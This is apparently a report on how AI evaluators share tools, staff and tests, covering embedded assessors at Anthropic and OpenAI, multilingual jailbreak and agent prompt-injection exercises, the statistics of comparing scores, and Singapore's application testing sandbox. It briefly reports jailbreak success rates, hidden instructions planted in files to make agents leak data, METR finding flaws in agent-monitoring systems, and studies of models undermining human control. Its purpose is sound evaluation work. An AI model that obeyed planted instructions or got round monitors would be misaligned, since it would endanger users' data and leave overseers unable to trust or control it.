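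Software that removes personal details also makes mistakes. If 5,000 letters contain four identifying details each and the software finds 99% of them, 200 details remain. A hospital can have people check the letters, but it is usually safer to write fictional cases that copy the difficulties of the real ones. If the test requires real records, the hospital should run the model on its own computers, or in an environment it controls, and share only the scores.

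Developers have the same problem with their users' conversations, which an evaluator could use to measure how often a safeguard fails in practice. The developer can run the evaluator's code on the conversations and return only the totals. It should combine very small groups, because a result like "one user in this town asked about this illness" may identify someone. To check that the code ran correctly, the evaluator can ask the developer to run the same code on a few artificial conversations with known answers.

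### What shared software saves

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open-source code in 2024. An evaluator defines a test in three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that sets out how the model should work on them, and a scorer that grades the result. Inspect connects to models from many developers, can run AI agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and keeps a log of each attempt. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released Moonshot in the same year. Moonshot combines benchmarks with red teaming and suits companies that want to test an application without writing much code. Users choose "recipes", which each pair a dataset with a scoring method, and can combine them in "cookbooks".

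Sharing mainly avoids duplicated work. If ten institutes each wrote their own software to connect to five developers' models, they would have to build 50 connections instead of the five needed with shared software. Institutes can also send each other the tests themselves instead of descriptions, and the recipients can read the logs to see why a model failed.

Testers using the software still have to decide how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what score is dangerous. Two institutes can run the same Inspect test and get different results because they chose different settings. Results also depend on the scorer, especially if it is another AI model. If a model succeeds at 10% of tasks and the scorer misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the measured success rate will be 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%. With a scorer that is wrong only 1% of the time, it will be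 10.8%.

Shared software can also spread mistakes. If a scoring program has a bug, every institute that uses it gets the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. For an important result, it is worth having at least one partner grade a sample by hand or with different software.

### Ways to share people

Much of what testers know, such as which odd results to investigate further, is hard to write down. Partners can share this knowledge by lending each other staff.

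In a secondment, someone works at another organisation for a fixed time but keeps their old job. Secondments can transfer a lot of knowledge. For example, a company engineer who spends six months at an institute might show it how to get much more out of a model. But the engineer would also see how the institute tests competitors' models, and then go back to their employer. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and eligible non-profits, but not from ordinary companies.

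Interagency teams such as TRAINS avoid commercial conflicts because everyone works for the government. They combine knowledge of weapons, intelligence and health, but don't know how a developer trained its model. Joint working groups provide some of that knowledge at low cost. Members stay with their own employers and share only what those employers have approved. AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025 worked well because the members had a particular system to fix. Groups without such a task can easily end up only talking.

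Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement because severe problems can arise while a company is still using a model internally, and because many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Testing the final version just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which Apollo traces to a much earlier stage of development.

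A single METR employee found several new vulnerabilities after spending only three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. In October 2026 METR reported similar findings at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

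### METR's staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a six-person METR team employee-like access. Anthropic also provides the team's computers and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes the team's access to internal tools as almost the same as that of the company's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. It can, however, require redactions.

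METR began a study at Anthropic in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study lasted eleven weeks and required the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

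METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. An outsider could have estimated the trend in benchmark scores, but would have found it much harder to identify the cause.

With inside access, METR could also compare Anthropic's private views with its public ones. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company considered it plausible that the factor was above 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from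 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The right to publish such disagreements is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement.

The public still can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

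When the chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the missing material, which METR, a private non-profit, had read. In its letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), Anthropic accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

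### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and repair training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish what it learns |
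| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is likely to follow |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the details. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.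 If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, may study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. The staff can ask for more access, and Transluce will report what OpenAI granted or refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

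The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks appear before release, this rule keeps the most important results from the public. Delaying publication until the model's release, or for a fixed number of months if OpenAI never releases it, would protect trade secrets and still let the public see the results eventually.

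The access also falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but criticises this shortfall. Many AI safety researchers have made the same criticism, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of the promise.

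### What a public body could copy

None of these evaluators is a government. They have no legal powers, and they don't answer to voters or a parliament. Their work inside Anthropic and OpenAI isn't joint evaluation in the strict sense either, because no public body contributes to it. But AISI, CAISI or a health ministry could borrow several of their terms:

- The evaluator publishes the conditions of its work and a list of the access it requested, received and didn't receive.
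- The company may remove confidential facts but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator may say whether the removals affected its conclusions.
- The company confirms or declines to confirm what employees have said, within a fixed time.
- Disputes can go to a board committee that doesn't depend on the managers responsible for the product.

METR's internal rules are also worth copying. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage if someone talks carelessly. Even a careful evaluator can be a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that they later tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake.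 METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

A public body could also improve on these arrangements by asking to have a few security-cleared officials read what the company removes from the public report. They could read it on the company's premises, which would leave fewer secret documents in government files. They could then tell ministers or a parliamentary committee whether the removed evidence supports the report's conclusions. This wouldn't satisfy everyone, but it is a realistic compromise between publishing trade secrets and relying entirely on one non-profit.

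### Independence, pay and changing employers

Evaluators who work inside a company get to know its staff, need its goodwill for the next project, and may hope for a job there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the audit. The essay also rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, because they have legal authority over a bank, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

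The objection to the comparison is sound. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, so the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all seems too strong. But no launch was at stake in that single disagreement, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major product.

Commercial ties can be at least as strong as social ones. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers of a firm's findings should know about such an offer, even though the firm may be honest. Gekker and colleagues set a good example by disclosing in their paper that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular, the testing firm that employs some of them. They also gave this statement to the independent reviewers before the review.

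Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by employing their own experts, but they struggle to match developers' pay. The US government's main pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers commonly offered more than $300,000, plus shares. AISI has advertised up to £145,000 for senior researchers, which is high for the British civil service but far less than a leading developer pays. Non-profits can raise money faster. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

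Staff move between AI developers and government institutes in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, later joined Anthropic. These moves bring useful knowledge, and an institute that refused to hire anyone from a developer would have few good candidates. But testers may be lenient with a company they hope to join, or take its competitors' secrets with them when they leave.

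OpenAI's programme has rules on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. A public institute could require the same, but a long ban on working for developers would make its jobs even harder to fill. A narrower rule is probably better, requiring staff to immediately report any job talks with a developer and stop working on its models, and to stay out of tests of a former employer's models for their first year. The institute would need enough people to replace them at short notice, which is hard for a team with only three specialists in biological weapons.

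## Running one test in several institutions

When two institutes run the same test on the same model, they can check their scores against each other. If the scores agree, a bug or an unusual choice by one team is less likely to have produced the result. Even competent teams often get different scores at first, and they have to find out why before anyone can rely on either score. Members of the International Network have tried this in three published exercises. They began with school mathematics and reading, went on to harmful requests in ten languages, and then tested AI agents that use tools.

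### Why competent teams get different scores

To score a model on a set of maths problems, a team turns each problem into a prompt, sends it to a running copy of the model, and has a program mark the answer. Each step involves choices that teams rarely report alongside the main result.

The prompt may contain only the problem and a short instruction, or it may add a few worked examples. It may also ask the model to reason step by step before answering, which usually helps with maths but makes the answer longer. If the team sets a low length limit, the model can reach it before giving its conclusion, and the program marks the answer wrong.

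A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of candidates. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects that choice, and two related settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens from the list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers group requests together. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished this best-practice document in July 2026.

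The document also warns about hosting. Many companies run open models for customers, and some store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory (quantisation) or accept only shorter texts. Two teams can therefore report the same model name after testing versions with materially different abilities.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves each task in 30% of attempts, a team that reports the average gets 30%, but a team that counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds gets 97%. The second measure is called pass@10. It is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, while the average is closer to what a customer would experience.

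With agents, teams also have to choose which tools and how many tokens the model may use. Finally, teams need a way to grade the results. A simple program that looks for "42" may reject "$42.00", and a judge (another AI model that grades the answers) may accept an answer that a person would find harmful.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and MMMLU covers fourteen languages. Members knew the first two were probably too easy for leading models, but they wanted to test their own procedures more than the model.

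| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers and to their length limits. After the correction, Singapore's score was 0.2 points below the American one. If Singapore had tested alone, it might well have published its original score of 89.9%, because that score is plausible.

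The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The ± figures look like standard errors, since they are about the size expected for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If so, the gap is about two standard errors (1.6/√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.05), slightly more than chance would usually produce. The UK doesn't seem to have used the same eight examples as the others, which may explain the gap.

On SQuAD2.0, the scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so an answer loses points for both missing and superfluous words. The American team had spent more time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points above the British team. Of the three scores, the American one is probably the best measure of how well the model can read, but it is less useful for predicting what somebody would get by typing a question without much thought.

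Only the US ran MMMLU, so this part of the pilot has no second score to compare. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team wrote its step-by-step reasoning examples in English for every language, and examples in each language might have helped the model. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, whom the Network can find more easily than any single institute.

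### Ten languages and 6,000 translated prompts

In the next exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025, members tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, give the full results without revealing which model was which.

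The English test had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated all or some of them into each of the other nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had a third model judge the answers. People at the participating institutes then marked the same answers, with each institute covering one to three languages.

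On average, the human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its instructions. In the Japanese team's tests, jailbreaking prompts worked on one of the models 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. On privacy, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

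The results on automated marking are probably more useful to other evaluators. The automated judge's marks differed from human marks on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. The judge often marked these answers as acceptable because of the warning.

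Even these percentages can make a judge look better than it is. Japan's annotators marked 400 answers from one model and found 81 unacceptable. The judge missed 40 of these, but it never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted, so it disagreed with them on only 10% of the answers. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported that 90% of the answers were acceptable instead of 80%. For the other model, the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers.

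Korea's four human reviewers weren't fully consistent either. They often disagreed with each other, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind when seeing the same answer again. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict and the model's identity, which may have influenced them. If so, people and the judge could disagree more than the published results show.

Translation also changed some of the questions. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. The Cantonese annotator, who applied Canadian law, pointed out that a prompt about getting around the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada. When a model's score differs between two languages, the evaluator has to check that the prompts are still equivalent.

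Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. This was the closest the exercise came to a true replication, but Vij and colleagues don't compare the new scores with Singapore's. Most of the published results come from a single run per language, so a reader can't tell how much they would vary from one run or institute to the next.

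A smaller part of the exercise, led by the UK, dealt with cybersecurity. The teams gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks in both English and Korean (800 attempts), and ten at each of about 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. They had agreed on the prompts and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made reviews faster than in the pilot, when the teams had to reconcile their methods afterwards.

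*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, cites the multilingual results and recommends that evaluators validate an AI judge separately for each language. It also recommends reporting results separately by language and type of harm, since a single average could hide a safeguard that fails completely in Telugu.

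### Agents that use tools

The July 2025 exercise was the largest so far. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The US did not take part.

#### Fraud and leaks

The fraud and leakage tests consisted of 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that an agent could mishandle, for example by posting a password along with some tweets. The tools only simulated these actions, so the tests put no real money or data at risk.

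Members adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Singapore ran the main tests, France tried another model and a different prompt for the judge, and Korea varied the temperature and the size of the models. The participating institutes checked the translations and marked the results in their own languages.

One agent used a large closed model and passed 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The other used a smaller open-weight model and passed 23% on average, with rates from 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but the tasks and models were different, so they don't prove that agents are less safe than chatbots.

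The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it mixes safety with skill. An agent that couldn't operate the tools failed the harmless tasks even if it did no damage, but the same weakness could help it pass the tasks with hidden instructions. The smaller model's pass rate on the leakage tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they learn the language better. France's team recommended a separate pass rate for each type of task, which would make such effects easier to see.

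With 156 tasks and one run, chance also affects the pass rates. At a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54/156), or 4 percentage points. If the results for two languages are treated as independent samples, they would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many of the differences in the report are smaller than that.

Two AI models served as judges, and human annotators disagreed with them more often than in the multilingual exercise. The disagreement rate ranged by language from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user wanted to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges rated this harmless. Singapore had kept the judges' verdicts separate from the main marking sheets this time, so the annotators were less likely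 to copy them.

#### Hacking tasks

In the cybersecurity tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, called E and F in the report, on 40 difficult tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each institute then changed some of these settings and kept the rest constant. Teams from Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the results.

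Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. E had reached the original limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself. When the teams removed a tool, the agents usually found a workaround, such as running commands from inside a Python program, but used many more tokens. Changing the prompt had no significant effect overall, whereas in the pilot the best prompt for SQuAD2.0 added almost 10 points. Evaluators can't assume that a setting will matter as much in their test as it did in someone else's.

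Temperature mattered for only one model, E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. (The report's list of key findings names F, but the detailed analysis points to E.) This is probably because the teams had used top-p and top-k to exclude unlikely tokens for F but not for E, so the same temperature allowed much more randomness in E.

The number of attempts affects both the score and its precision. E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and F did the same with 45. With one attempt per task, much of the result would have been luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten were probably more than the teams needed for an average score.

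Some failures came mainly from faults in the tasks rather than from the models. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent had to download a file that its isolated computer couldn't reach, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. These faults may have made both models look weaker than they are.

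### What open models leave out

The models in the main tests were all open-weight, except for the larger agent in the fraud and leakage tests. Using open weights avoids most of the access problem. Each institute can keep the same files unchanged for months, and members can exchange complete transcripts because neither the model nor the public benchmarks are secret.

Using open models also limits what the exercises show. Anyone could already use these models, so a worrying result couldn't delay their release. The best closed models are more capable and may respond differently to changes in settings. Seah and colleagues warn that a token limit that was generous for E and F could be too low for a better model. Closed products also come with filters and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks.

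A joint test of an unreleased model would be harder to organise. The developer would have to give several institutes the same version at the same time, and its government might object, as the White House did in September 2026. The institutes would also have to compare results without showing each other everything. They could exchange a list of question numbers marked right or wrong, along with the settings they used, and keep the questions and answers private.

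No such test has been published. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's role in the Network's joint work and found no published exercise more recent than the one on agents.

### A protocol for joint tests

The Network wrote its July 2026 guidance for a single outside evaluator who runs an existing, automatically scored test. It leaves out agents, red teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave. With some additions from the exercises, however, it makes a good basis for a joint protocol:

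1. Write down the question. "How good is the model at chemistry?" is too vague. "What share of these graduate-level questions does it answer correctly with the best prompt we can find?" tells the teams what to measure and how hard to try.
2. Fix the settings and the scoring before the main run. The plan should name the exact model version, the host, the prompt, the temperature, top-p and top-k, the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools, and whether safeguards are on. It should also say how the teams will combine repeated attempts into one score.
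3. Run a small pilot at every institute. A handful of questions is often enough to reveal answers that break off too early or a scoring program that rejects correct ones. If the developer or others have published a score for the same test, the teams should look into any large difference.
4. Keep complete logs of the prompts, answers, tool calls and judges' reasons, along with the version of the code. Labels should distinguish trial runs from the final one.
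5. Compare transcripts, beginning with the questions on which the institutes disagree.
6. Correct the mistakes, record each change, and run the whole test again.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be the same for everyone, but the way the model produces its answers can differ. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly on another, so using identical prompts to compare models can be unfair. For a joint test of one model, it is probably simplest to do two runs. In one, all institutes use identical settings, and any gap between their scores points to chance or a mistake. In the other, each team tries to get the best score it can, and the differences show how much a score can gain from better elicitation.

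Teams need to tune their prompts on different questions from those in the final test, or they may end up with a prompt that works well only on the test questions. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. If 25% go to the final test, a test of 500 questions requires about 2,000 in total. That is expensive if experts have to write them, but the percentages are a rule of thumb, and partners who have already agreed on most settings can use far fewer questions for tuning.

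When an AI model acts as the judge, people should check a sample of its verdicts. Given the Japanese results, the sample should probably include enough harmful answers to estimate how many the judge misses in each language. For agents, the teams should also confirm that every task can be solved with the tools and files provided, and try a few settings on a handful of typical tasks before deciding which settings to use.

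### Chance or a difference in set-up

Suppose institutes A and B put the same 500 questions to the same model, with one attempt per question and supposedly identical settings. A reports a score of 62% and B reports 67%. They want to know whether the 5-point gap is due to chance.

The usual formula treats the two results as independent samples:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.67 × 0.33/500) ≈ 0.030

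The gap of 0.05 is about 1.65 times its standard error of 0.030. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the institutes might conclude that they agree.

But the samples aren't independent, because both institutes used the same questions. A question that is hard for the model at A is usually hard for it at B as well. The formula ignores this and so overestimates how much the gap would vary by chance. It is better to compare the results question by question:

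| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 290 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 45 | 145 |

The 435 questions with the same result at both institutes say nothing about which set-up scores higher. On the other 65, B was right 45 times and A 20 times. If the set-ups were equivalent, each of these questions would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. Statisticians call the comparison McNemar's test:

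z = (45 − 20)/√(45 + 20) = 25/8.06 ≈ 3.1

If the set-ups were equivalent, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 tests. The institutes should therefore look for a difference in how they ran the test, starting with the 45 questions that only B got right.

Suppose they read these transcripts and find that 28 of A's answers stopped at the token limit and that A's scoring program rejected another 5 because of their format. A corrects both errors and reruns all 500 questions, because rerunning only those marked wrong could raise its score by chance but never lower it. A's new score is 66.4%. B is now ahead on 22 questions and A on 19, so z = 3/√41 ≈ 0.5, and chance alone could explain the difference.

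If each institute makes several attempts per question, the teams can subtract B's success rate on each question from A's. The standard error of the average difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. With 79 questions and s = 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√79, or about 2.3 percentage points, so a 4-point gap could still be due to chance.

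None of these calculations can reveal a mistake that both institutes share, such as a wrong answer key, so the institutes should also read some of the 145 questions that the model got wrong at both.

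## Testing applications already in use

The International Network's exercises tested models and agents on tasks the institutes had chosen. A hospital or an airport, however, has to test a complete application, not just the model inside it. Since 2025 Singapore has paired such organisations with specialist testing firms, and financial regulators in Hong Kong and the UK run their own programmes.

### Why a safe model can make an unreliable application

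The AI Verify Foundation (2025), which runs Singapore's programme with its parent agency IMDA, attributes the difference to context and complexity. Context determines what counts as a failure. An invented detail is a nuisance in a staff helpdesk but can hurt someone in a hospital. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, worried about unfair bias. The fact-checking service Checkmate worried that attackers might get it to label a scam message as genuine. Even if all three used the same model, a general safety test would cover only part of what they need to know.

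An application's complexity comes from the components around the model. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in the organisation's documents and the model answers from them. If the search returns last year's price list, the customer gets a wrong price even though the model read the list correctly. Errors also accumulate across steps. If an application has to find the right document, extract the right figure and apply the right rule, and does each correctly 95% of the time, it gets all three right in about 86% of cases (0.95³), assuming that the errors are independent.

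An application can also get worse after launch. The *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that firms raised data drift, in which the data an application receives gradually becomes less like the data its developers trained it on. A few firms added that testers usually examine models one at a time, while companies increasingly chain them together. Public benchmarks cover little of this, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends them only as a possible starting point.

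### Singapore's programme since 2023

IMDA and the Foundation began in October 2023 with the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox. They published a draft catalogue that sorted existing tests by subject and method, and recommended a minimum set of tests. According to Baker McKenzie's *AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launch first-of-its-kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*, IMDA wanted each project to include a model developer, a company building an application and an outside tester, because model developers had most of the testing expertise.

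The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, no longer required a model developer. It paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Canada, France and Taiwan. Nine applications were fully in production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules:

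- The application uses at least one large language model or multimodal model, which also handles images or sound.
- It is live or due to go live, so pure experiments don't qualify.
- The exercise consists of technical tests and not of checks on procedures.
- The tester examines the whole application and not just the model inside it.
- The tester is a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

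The requirement for an outside tester probably adds the most credibility, but not every public programme has this requirement. In the AI Airlock, run by the UK's medicines regulator (the MHRA), participants carried out all the tests and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

On 7 July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Deployers can apply at any time, but the application they want tested must add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know, for example because it is an agent or comes from an industry that the pilot didn't cover. IMDA and the Foundation introduce deployers to suitable testers, and each deployer chooses one after commercial discussions. The deployer and tester then have up to three months to test the application and write a case study.

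The government mainly supplies introductions, advice and the Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing for hallucination (invented facts), undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says the organisers were also working towards paying part of the testers' fees. One criterion for this money is that the testing takes place in Singapore.

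Participants run the tests on their own systems, not in an isolated computing environment as the programme's name might suggest, and can use the Foundation's open-source tools. They don't receive regulatory approval or a certificate. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects, and officials see the results only if the deployer or tester asks for this. These terms make it easier for a company to let an outside tester look for flaws in its product, but they also mean that a tester could find a dangerous flaw without any public body being told.

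AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies by May 2026. The latest cohort had 13 pairs. The total therefore seems to include the pilot's 17, which would mean that the sandbox added 13 applications in its first ten months, a modest number for a programme open to the whole world. But three deployers from the pilot (Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology firm NCS) returned, each with a different tester, so they presumably found the pilot worthwhile.

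### Summaries of bowel examinations

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads a doctor's report on a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) and a laboratory's report on the tissue removed. It drafts a summary and recommends follow-up according to the guidelines of an American medical task force. The application runs on a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude.

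The hospital chose to test for wrong facts and for recommendations that depart from the guidelines. It also had doubts about a ready-made automatic score that it was using to judge the summaries. It hoped to use the application widely without having a person check every summary, which would be safe only if the score agreed with the experts. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) case study describes how SoftServe, a digital consulting firm, approached the problem:

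1. The hospital provided about 100 anonymised sets of past reports. Its experts had recorded the correct recommendation and the correct values of eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps (growths in the bowel).
2. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed, machine-readable format.
3. A short program compared each fact with the experts' answer, and then did the same for the recommendation.
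4. Other checks looked for contradictions. If the application found no adenomas, a common type of polyp, it shouldn't give a size for the largest one. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines out as a program, to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts that the application had extracted.

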